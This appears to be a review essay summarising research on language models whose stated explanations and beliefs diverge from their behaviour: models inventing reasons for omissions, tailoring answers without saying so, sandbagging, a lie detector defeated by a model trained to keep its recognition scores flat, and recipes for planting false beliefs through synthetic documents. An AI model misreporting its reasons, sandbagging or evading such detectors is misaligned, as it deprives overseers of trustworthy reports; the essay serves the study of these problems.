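In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". Each question has an item that the models almost always include, such as Einstein in this case. The researchers inserted a thought into the model's own reasoning, telling it to leave that item out. One version gave an absurd reason (Einstein is human, and the model hates humans) and the other a mild one (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name). They then asked the models why the item was missing.

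| Model | Still listed the item (absurd reason) | Admitted the reason | Still listed the item (mild reason) | Admitted the reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted thought, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the thought caused the omission. When the models didn't admit this, they usually gave another respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. In one printed admission, the model describes the instruction that appeared in its private reasoning, so it had access to that text when it explained itself.

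The admission rates seem to be calculated over all responses, including those in which the model still listed the item and so there was nothing to admit. Excluding those responses could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for mild reasons from 35% to as much as 63%, but its rate for absurd reasons would stay below 7%.

Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3 8B's activations during the invented explanations aligned with directions associated with sycophancy and, less strongly, dishonesty. They take this as a sign of a systematic pattern. Comparing these explanations with truthful ones of the same kind would make this more convincing, since an apologetic answer to a user's complaint may look sycophantic whether or not it is true.

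### Knowing the user, or suspecting a test

An agent that can read a user's email could infer her politics and adjust its advice without telling her. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with a profile, emails, Slack messages, personal notes or browsing history that hinted at the user's views. This material appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

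Every model was less likely to write down a decision to tailor its answer when the clue to the user's preference came from a tool, or when it had to infer the preference from raw material. When the clue came from a tool, answers that matched the preference without a written decision to tailor them were 3 to 21 percentage points more common. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points.

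However, the answers matched the user's preference in only 43 to 58% of the cases that Gema and colleagues counted. Each scenario appears with users on both sides, so a model that ignored the clue and took a side would match about half the time. In many cases, the model may therefore have had no tailoring to record. The match rate was lowest for raw tool results, so coincidence may also explain some of the difference between tools and messages.

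A model might also behave well because a scenario looks like a test, without saying so. The basic design is hard to apply here because, although a researcher can delete a hint, making a scenario look less like a test usually changes much else about it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a question with no clean experiment to settle it. They note that in its published assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic looks for unspoken test awareness with tools that read activations, and is mostly cautious about how far to trust the results.

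Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools on cases where they could check the answer, because they had edited real prompts to find out what caused odd behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted which edits would change a model's behaviour, and did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. This is discouraging for harder questions like test awareness, where researchers can't check the answer.

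### Characters who overhear too much

A model playing a character in a game often receives information the character shouldn't have. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), one character who doesn't speak Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what the mechanics said. The model has read the Spanish sentence, but the character should say he didn't understand it.

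Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The score, net use, is the percentage of replies that mention the scene's own object or place minus the percentage that mention the twin's. If 80 of 100 replies mention the mirror or the warehouse and 8 mention the twin's object or place, net use is 72 points. A character who is only guessing should mention both scenes' objects and places equally often and score about zero.

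Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. In a separate prompt, Zhang asked the models out of character whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes. In the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was still 68 points. Some replies contradict themselves. For example, one character says he can't understand a word and then mentions the parking lot.

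The leaks affected the models' choices as well as what they said. When four of the models had to choose which of two places to search, changing the hidden fact from one place to the other made them choose the new place 49 to 63 percentage points more often.

Most of the leading commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored 1 point or less in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 for unknown languages, but only 3 with more reasoning. Reasoning helped most open-weight models little. Formatting could matter more than the model, since changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma 4 31B's score for unheard speech from 0 to 62 points.

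These models deny having information only on a character's behalf. They describe the character's limits accurately and then write lines that ignore them. Similarly, Gemma 2 wrote that untried buttons had infinite scores and then pressed one it had already tried. The dependable remedy was to replace what the character couldn't perceive with what it could still observe, which cut net use from 61 points to zero in a second set of scenes.

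### Concealment, ignorance, habit and role

A model may falsely deny having information for at least four reasons. It may be concealing something, it may have no access to the causes of its output, it may be repeating a disclaimer it learned in training, or it may be playing a character who would deny it.

If a model is concealing information, its denials should depend on whether they could deceive anyone and on how damaging the truth would be. Shkolnikov's comparison of informed and uninformed managers is the most direct test of this, though the reminder in the prompt weakens it. Qwen3 235B admitted mild reasons more often (71%) than hateful ones (18%), which also fits concealment. But training that discourages hateful sentences of any kind could produce the same gap without any aim to mislead.

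When a model misreports why it did something, a good explanation is that it lacks access to the reason. Karvonen and colleagues used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to repeat Binder and colleagues' comparison, asking the models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A model that explains its own answer may therefore be guessing from the same evidence as an outside observer.

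A model can't report a choice that it never made. When Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE", their later answers were spread across all ten. The text up to that point was identical in every run, so no run contained a choice that the others lacked. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% probability.

Some researchers have tried to show that models have information about faults in their reasoning that they don't mention. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) had models grade their own reasoning in a fresh conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one. But it also wrongly flagged 40 of the other 56, so it may just flag too many answers.

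When a model denies having something written in its prompt, such as Alpha's tip, the cause can't be lack of access, but it can be a learned disclaimer. Training may have taught an assistant to say that it can't see personal information, just as training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know an answer it can give. Researchers can test for this by asking an assistant whether it knows the user's city, both with the city in the prompt and without it. If the assistant denies knowing equally often in both conditions, the denial is a habit.

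Shkolnikov illustrates the point with a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The machine trades and then hides the fact a quarter of the time, but the second flip doesn't depend on the first. GPT-OSS-120B's answers seem to reflect a similar habit. In 819 cases where it followed a hint, none of its answers contained any of the keywords, whether the hint came from a professor or a stolen key.

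Alpha is a fictional character, and a model that continues a story about a trader under pressure may write the denial that fits the story. Researchers can test this by changing the model's role while keeping the information the same. Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that the experiment scored the model separately, then made the two goals conflict. Both goals affected the denials, but the model's own score had the larger effect (6 points versus 1 for Gemma, 11 versus 3 for Qwen). So the character's interests don't fully explain the denials, though the model's own goal also came from the prompt. In Zhang's scenes, models that wrote the character's line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models that played the character.

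More than one of these explanations can be true, and even a denial made while playing a role can mislead a real manager if the agent making it has real tools.

### Hidden or missing knowledge

In the experiments with tips and hints, the researchers know that the model has the information because they put it in the text. When the model may have learned the information in training, a wrong answer could mean that it is hiding the right answer or that it never knew it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method, the Concealed Information Test, to this problem. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime, such as the weapon, among plausible decoys. A suspect who recognises the weapon responds to it more strongly than to the decoys, even if he denies recognising it.

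The version for models uses multiple-choice questions. From questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the researcher records the activations *x* at the last token of each option and calculates a recognition direction:

*w* = average over questions of (*x* of the right option − mean *x* of the wrong options).

For a new question, each option *j* gets the score *rⱼ* = *xⱼ* · *w*, and the option with the highest score is the one that the model "recognises". To flag concealment, the researcher calculates

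*D* = highest score − score of the option that the model gave.

If the four options score 0.2, 1.5, 0.3 and −0.1, *D* is 1.3 when the model answers with the first and 0 when it answers with the second. If the model doesn't know the answer, the scores should all be similar and *D* small. The detector takes its direction from an unmodified copy of the same model, so outsiders can't use it without one.

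When prompts told eight models to answer deceptively, the highest-scoring option was the right one 70 to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it was right 28 to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The method also reached 93% on a model that another team had trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

The result was different after unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. Other researchers have recovered some unlearned knowledge with a little further training, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

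There is some evidence that the model uses the information this method reads. Such evidence was missing for many of the probes described earlier. Adding the recognition direction to a wrong option's activations made Gemma 2 choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Still, a large *D* shows only that the answer and the internal score disagree. A model that recognises the right option but fails to act on it would get the same *D* as one that hides it.

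On a model that Dingeto trained to underperform, the detector separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.65 for a method that used only the model's outputs. On the password-protected model, the detector scored 0.89 and the output-only method scored 0.85.

The method fails against a model trained to evade it. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly after a trigger, to underperform without the trigger, and to keep its recognition scores flat. The scores fell to the level seen on questions the model didn't know, although it still answered 71% of questions correctly after the trigger. An auditor who sees flat scores therefore can't tell whether the model never learned the answer, lost it through unlearning, or learned to hide it from this test.

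## Facts taught by training documents, model editing or prompts

Researchers can avoid doubts about what a model knew by teaching it a claim themselves. They choose a false one, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), and check whether the model's answers and actions reflect it. They can also compare the model with a copy that never learned it. A false claim is easier to trace than a true one, because a model that acts correctly may have worked out the answer on the spot, while a model that sets an oven to 450°F for a cake almost certainly got the number from the researchers.

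A model that has been taught a claim may not believe it. It may be pretending to believe it, or it may believe it only in some contexts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check a planted fact with much the same tests they would use for any other belief.

### Three ways to plant a fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on 24 false facts, which they sorted into four grades of plausibility. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B.

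| Grade | Example | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent event | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing, because the model's training data end earlier |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some news coverage |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
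| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic physics |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description answers questions that a one-sentence statement of the fact leaves open, such as whether a year would be the same length under a different law of gravity.

The simplest method is prompting, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts that presented the fact as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

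Model editing changes the network's weights directly, without training on a body of text. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which treats part of the network as a lookup table. Each edit specifies the start of a sentence about a subject, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", along with the old ending (350°F) and the new one (450°F). AlphaEdit takes the activations at the last token of the subject as a key, then adjusts the weights so that this key leads to the new ending.

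Model editing suits short facts better than stories. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences, and short sentences lost their context. For example, a model can't tell which amendment "passed by 52%-48%" refers to. Longer sentences made the key (the activations that trigger the edit) less precise, because the activations at any token also carry information about the words before it.

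Synthetic document fine-tuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described in April 2025, trains the model on text that takes the fact for granted. It has three steps:

1. A language model thinks up kinds of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), then ideas for each kind, and writes and revises the documents. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 per fact, averaging about 500 tokens.
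2. The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
3. They train the model to predict the next token, as in its original training, but don't train it to produce the tag.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on 40,000 documents about the drug Relyvrio may mention it to someone who asks about careers in health policy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds traces of such training inside the network too. This complicates any test of belief, since a model may use a fact in a task only because its training has made it keep returning to the subject.

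### From a recipe to a repair budget

Researchers who edit models usually check whether the model gets the edited sentence right, whether it gets paraphrases right, and whether its unrelated answers stay the same. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses these three measures and a dataset that tests longer chains of facts. In an example from *ACE* (2025), an edit changes an athlete's sport from basketball to football, so the model's answer about the country where his sport originated should also change, from the United States to Italy.

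Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, which is how closely a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. After the direct question about cakes, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe, and asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. Their most remote question was to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response fitted the false version or the true one.

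In these tasks, prompted models and document-trained models mostly used the planted facts, except for the egregious ones, while edited models mostly did not. Editing often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact and left the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged.

When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the fact much less in indirect tasks. A model can therefore readily state a fact when asked but make little use of it when acting.

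These tests are lenient in some respects. The researchers left out responses that didn't clearly fit either version, so a model that wrote about ovens without needing to give a temperature didn't count as failing to use the fact. For recent events, the original model's responses often fit the false version anyway, because the real events were surprising and the false version was that they hadn't happened.

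The "agentic" tasks are also more like writing exercises than agent work. One planted claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. In the printed test of this claim, the prompt lists tools for improving a trading program, and the model replies with a plan and some code in one message. The prompt also says that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain levels, which reveals much of the planted claim.

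A model can mention a fact without relying on it. The researchers asked models to estimate the yearly tuition income of university programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for growing demand and estimated $23 million. The edited model didn't mention the effect and estimated $23.4 million, while the document-trained model estimated $66 million. These are single responses, so the difference may be due to chance, but they show why it is better to compare the numbers than to look for the fact in the text.

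### What survives a challenge

The methods differ most when someone questions the planted claim. The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually kept it.

One planted fact was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they actually rejected it. Under this instruction, the prompted model said that voters had rejected the amendment, and the document-trained model said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers told the document-trained model that another system with false beliefs had written the account and asked what errors it contained, the model quibbled about a six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

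Longer reasoning didn't help much. When Qwen3 32B was trained on the cake documents, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. Across six facts, the models switched between the taught claim and the conflicting one partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

Slocum and colleagues also tested models in situations where acting on the false fact would cause real harm. They compared models trained on documents with a model told to pretend the fact was true. The model told to pretend dropped the subtle facts and the earlier events far more often. Since a belief shouldn't depend on the stakes, this is some of the best evidence in the study that training on documents does more than teach a model to pretend.

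The planted facts held up much less well against written evidence. When a simulated web search returned the true account, document-trained models often abandoned the false one. But a search result supporting the false account swayed the original model about as easily, so this is better evidence of how readily models accept what they read than of how firmly they hold planted facts. Still, an agent with a browser could quickly lose a belief that its developers had planted.

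Probe results were mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained one kind of truth probe on quiz questions unrelated to the planted facts. In both prompted and document-trained models, it classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the prompted models often rejected the same claims when told to think for themselves, so a truth probe may be detecting what the text asserts rather than what the model believes.

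In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to tell truth from falsehood on all but one fact, including facts that weren't planted, and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about recent events and three of the five about earlier ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that a fact can be represented differently inside the network without the model disbelieving it. For example, the synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have relied on that difference.

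### Using a law and calling it false

A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse-cube law uses that law to solve physics problems. Under this false law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. Planted beliefs about gravity also affect models' estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that states the inverse-cube law, the model correctly says that the law is false.

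The training evidently didn't erase what the model already knew, since the inverse-square law must appear very often in its original training text. The wording of a request seems to determine which law the model uses. A physics problem assumes some law, as the planted documents do. A request for criticism prompts the model to look for an error, and an inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate. The Kansas model received the same kind of request and found nothing wrong with the result of the vote, so asking for criticism isn't enough when the model originally knew little about the subject.

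This differs from the knowing-doing gap in the bandit experiments, where Gemma wrote down a rule and broke it within one response. The gravity model's report and its action draw on different knowledge. A developer would conclude that planting the law had failed if they only asked the model to criticise it, but that it had worked if they only set the model physics problems. If believing something means tending to act as if it were true, the model believes the law only some of the time.

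Slocum and colleagues looked for a way to predict which planted facts a model would come to accept. Before any planting, they asked the model to rate each claim from impossible to true, but these stated ratings predicted acceptance fairly poorly. The probability that the same model gave the false answer to a multiple-choice question was a much better predictor, explaining around 60% of the variation on most tests.

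### Documents that announce they are false

Slocum and colleagues also placed a notice at the top of every document, warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Some versions listed exactly which claims were false, and one described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened the planted beliefs only for egregious facts.

Models can absorb the claim in such documents even though, when asked directly whether the documents are trustworthy, they easily identify the notice and say the documents are false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may not use its critical abilities during training, or that it may recognise the falsehood and learn the claim anyway. Below the notice, the document still asserts the fact throughout, so the result doesn't show that models learn a false claim from an article that debunks it.

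One change prevented the training from planting false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt described the facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer acted on them. The researchers suspect the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

### Teaching a model to believe its prompt

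Training on documents requires a new run for every fact, while prompting is easy but instills beliefs only shallowly. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to combine the advantages of both. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many different false facts. The prompt before each document stated its fact inside a special tag. They then put an unseen fact in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

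The belief rate counts a response only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Part of this gain comes from a change in whether the model attributes facts to the prompt. The original model often went along with a fact in the tag, but it usually said where the fact came from. In a smaller experiment, it acted on unseen facts in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of responses. Training on 40 facts with 500 documents each raised the first figure to 57% and the second to 32%. Someone who says "according to the briefing, the bridge is closed" and takes another road is acting on the briefing, so a low belief rate doesn't mean the model ignored the fact.

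On indirect questions and rough estimates, the new model reasoned from most kinds of fact nearly as often as separate models each trained on one fact. It did worse than those models on questions that assumed the fact was false, and when a user twice insisted that it was wrong. In one test, the planted fact in the tag is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The user remarks that the city is on the Atlantic coast and asks for the best ferry routes to see the skyline. A model that holds the planted fact has to correct the user.

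The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate in several tests, but the reward closely resembles what the tests measure, and Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may simply have learned not to mention the source.

They therefore also read the activations with a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would favour in the output. When the original model processed text asserting a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. This is evidence that the model doesn't internally represent the fact as false, though a model can also lack such a representation for a claim that it is merely going along with.

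Sutradhar and Roger hoped to use the method in safety tests, for instance to make a model believe that nobody is testing it. In their first trials, the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt. For facts about the model's own situation, they measured only whether its behaviour changed and made no claim about its beliefs.

### Beliefs about other people and about oneself

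Planted facts can also concern the people a model deals with. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3 32B on four sets of documents about the same 1,625 uses of AI. One set described users as mostly trying to help others, another as mostly exploiting others, a third as advancing themselves, and a fourth as simply completing tasks.

The models expressed these views when asked, and the views affected their behaviour. The copy trained on exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In the trust game described earlier, it sent less of its $10 than the copy trained on helpful users.

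However, the transfers didn't always follow the models' forecasts. After reading that an AI user had been generous in ten earlier exchanges, both copies expected to get back about $15 if they sent all $10. The copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the one trained on exploitative users $3.70. On those forecasts, each dollar sent would earn a profit of about 50 cents, so an agent interested only in money would send everything. The wary copy may have been risk-averse, or its training may have changed its preferences about how to treat users more than its expectations of them. A second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, showed a similar split with strangers. Its wary copy forecast slightly higher returns than the trusting copy ($13.20 against $12.60) but sent only $1.10, against $3.40.

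The same problem can make a practical use of planted beliefs fail. Training a model to cheat on its tests can make it misbehave much more widely, and researchers have hoped to prevent this by first changing the model's beliefs about such cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that planting the belief through documents did not prevent the wider misbehavior.

A belief can also take hold when the training text never states it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) borrowed a theory from cognitive therapy that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how a person reacts, explains events and copes. They trained ten open-weight models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from one such belief. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

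The researchers then tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each situation has six possible replies, one for each of six beliefs. On types of questions that the training hadn't covered, the models chose the reply expressing the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time, up from 17%. The shift was partly specific to the trained belief. When a model chose a reply that matched its trained belief in being negative or positive, it picked the one for that exact belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance. Training on the belief of being unlovable was an exception, since it increased choices of the "worthless" reply more than choices of the "unlovable" one.

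Some unrelated behaviour changed as well. On factual questions that both groups could answer correctly, models trained to feel incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to feel capable. When "I don't know" was not an option, the two groups got about equally many questions right. This resembles the false denials described earlier, but here the cause is known, because the models had picked up their view of themselves from remarks about everyday mishaps. Models trained to feel worthless were also less likely to state a need of their own.

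Many other results did not match the theory. Several of the 17 measures of behaviour changed with any negative belief, and willingness to conform didn't change. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions of money more often, the reverse of the prediction. Models trained to feel unlovable showed no clear, distinct pattern. A person who feels incapable should show it most at work or in an exam, but the models shifted about equally in every kind of situation. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral prompt, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. So the models had partly learned to favour certain sentences, whatever the question.

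### Facts that agents find and don't use

Agents often learn relevant facts while they work, from a file, a manual or their own notes. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with such facts by planting the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. In command-line tasks, they put it in a file called solution.sh in the working directory. In AppWorld, a set of errands in simulated apps, the help text described a command that would return the full solution.

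In the command-line tasks, agents came across the file in 79 to 81% of runs but read or ran it in only 37 to 50%. In AppWorld, they saw the help text in over 90% of runs and used the command in fewer than 7%. One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw the help text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%, although it completed only about 40% of the tasks without the solution.

Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity. An agent might also leave the solution alone because using it looks like cheating, which is how many developers would want it to behave. In the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it found 18% of the time with little reasoning and 46% with a lot. This counts against the cheating explanation, because more reasoning should strengthen an agent's reluctance to cheat, or at least not weaken it. In AppWorld, however, use stayed near zero at every level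 of reasoning, so this reluctance may matter more there.

It is also unclear how much these agents knew. Engländer and colleagues counted a solution as discovered when it appeared in the agent's context, but an agent can easily overlook a file name in a long listing. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of a gap between knowing and doing than cases where a model writes down a fact and then ignores it.

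Agents with a memory of past sessions can have the right information and still not act on it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that recognise that a user's preference has changed but still let the old one influence their answer. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a simple memory system retrieved the rules an agent needed, but the agent failed to apply them. Presenting the same rules more clearly closed most of the gap, much as repeating its own earlier answers helped the fast system JEV choose correctly.

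## Training that brings statements and actions into agreement

Developers can bring a model's statements and actions into agreement by training the statements, the actions or both. If the two agree more often afterwards, they may now draw on the same information inside the model, or the model may have learned to produce each separately, with the two matching on the cases used in training. Testing the model on other cases helps distinguish these explanations.

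### Rewarding better moves

Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B usually failed to press an untried button even after working out that it should. To try to fix this, they used reinforcement learning to train the smaller 2B and 9B versions for 30,000 updates on a pool of 512 bandits. On each turn the model wrote its reasoning and named a button, and training made responses more likely when they led to high rewards. The reward depended on the button, not the reasoning.

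In both models, training lowered regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not always pressing the best button. Before training, the 2B model tried about four of ten buttons in 50 presses. During training, the number fell at first, then rose to about five. When the researchers added a point for pressing an untried button during training, the number rose to about seven.

A model could earn that bonus by pressing new buttons whatever its reasoning concluded. The researchers also trained a model to copy 32,000 games played by the upper-confidence-bound rule, once with the calculations written out and once with only the button presses. Both versions lost about as little reward as the rule. The second version states no analysis, so good play can't show that a model acts on the analysis it states.

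The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it measured the gap only in the 27B model and trained only the other two. It bases this conclusion on the trained models playing better. A direct test would compare the scores a model writes with the button it presses, before and after training.

*PaperGuide* makes that comparison after training an agent for a different task, answering questions about scientific papers by searching them with tools. The agent writes a plan and then carries it out. In its first training examples, another model wrote each plan afterwards by summarising the actions, so the two always match. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, with a separate reward for plans that the agent wrote confidently and that led to a correct answer. Neither reward depends on whether the agent followed its plan.

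On the three-button bandit test, the trained version of Qwen 2.5 7B pressed the best button in 50.3% of the steps in which it had identified that button, up from 41.6%. The researchers hadn't trained it on bandits, so this is some evidence of transfer. But the trained model identified the best button in only 16.5% of steps, not much more often than the original. Choosing at random would identify the best button a third of the time, so many responses may have contained no usable analysis. Random presses would also hit it a third of the time, so even 50.3% is a modest success.

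### Rewarding accurate claims to know

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that mainly targets a model's reports of whether it knows an answer. The method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), puts each trivia question to the model in two separate sessions, one asking for the answer and the other asking whether the model knows it.

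Ordinary training can't easily optimize a model for a score that depends on two sessions at once. ESMA instead makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, and scores every copy on both questions. It then moves the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored well, and repeats the process.

| | Model says it knows | Model says it doesn't know |
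| --- | --- | --- |
| Its answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Its answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

In effect, the reward is one point for a right answer and one for an accurate claim about whether the model knows the answer. If only the claim earned a point, a model could get full marks by answering every question wrongly on purpose and claiming ignorance each time, which would bring its claims into agreement with its answers by making the answers worse.

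Counting how often the claims match the answers is also a poor measure of self-knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched in 90.7% of cases, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by always claiming to know. Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is how often the model claims to know when its answer is right, the false alarm rate is how often it does so when its answer is wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model whose claims carry no information scores 0, and a score of 1 counts as moderate.

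ESMA raised *d*′ in all five open models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tested for comparison, scored about 0.95. The paper's figures imply that Qwen 2.5 3B originally claimed to know the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these rates were 71% and 31%. Its accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so training changed its answers as well as its claims to know them.

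The best evidence that the improvement goes beyond the trained question comes from a prompt that ESMA had never used, which let models answer "I don't know". After training, Qwen 2.5 3B's choice between answering and abstaining matched its knowledge in 78% of cases, up from 60%. Abstaining in place of answering is an action, so training on a claim about knowledge also changed what the model did.

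Another transfer test is less convincing. The researchers taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the answers to questions about invented events, then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia. On the invented events, *d*′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, but the share of claims that matched the answers fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. The model got 48.9% of these questions wrong, so always claiming ignorance would have matched 48.9% of the time. The figures are consistent only if the model almost always claimed ignorance, which would mean the gain in *d*′ comes from a handful of questions.

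### Teaching a model its own record

A developer could instead measure what a model does and train it to report the result. Blandfort and Pawar, whose tests found little self-knowledge in models without this training, used this approach on four models. Each training prompt showed example questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer with "yes". The target answer was the model's measured rate.

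The researchers then tested how well each model could forecast its tendency to say yes on kinds of questions that the training had left out. All four models improved, but the training also changed how often they said yes. Qwen 2.5 72B's forecasts correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so they partly described its old behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B's tendency changed the most, by an average of 27 percentage points, while Gemma 4 31B's changed by only 5. To get an accurate report, a developer might have to repeat the measurement and training until the behaviour stopped changing.

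Training can also improve a model's forecasts of its own behaviour by making that behaviour more like other models'. On the discrimination evaluation, the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. A prediction based only on other models' behaviour improved by 0.13, so only the remaining 0.09 can count as Llama learning about itself. This remainder was 0.29 for Gemma, but the gains didn't extend consistently to sycophancy or exam performance.

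Blandfort and Pawar offer a conjecture about why such training is so narrow. When a model is about to answer a prompt, its activations already contain information about the coming reply, such as its second word, and training only has to connect that information to the model's report. The activations for any one prompt don't contain the rate at which the model does something across many situations, so training could only store that rate as a fact to recite, with no link to the process that produces the behaviour. They suggest testing this with a probe that looks for a model's own rates in its activations.

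### Training admissions

Developers may want a model to admit misconduct even if the training does nothing to prevent it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations based on 385 school-level questions. The assistant answers half of the conversations' questions correctly and the rest wrongly. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. Because the training includes the wrong answers as well as the admissions, it deliberately teaches the model to make some mistakes.

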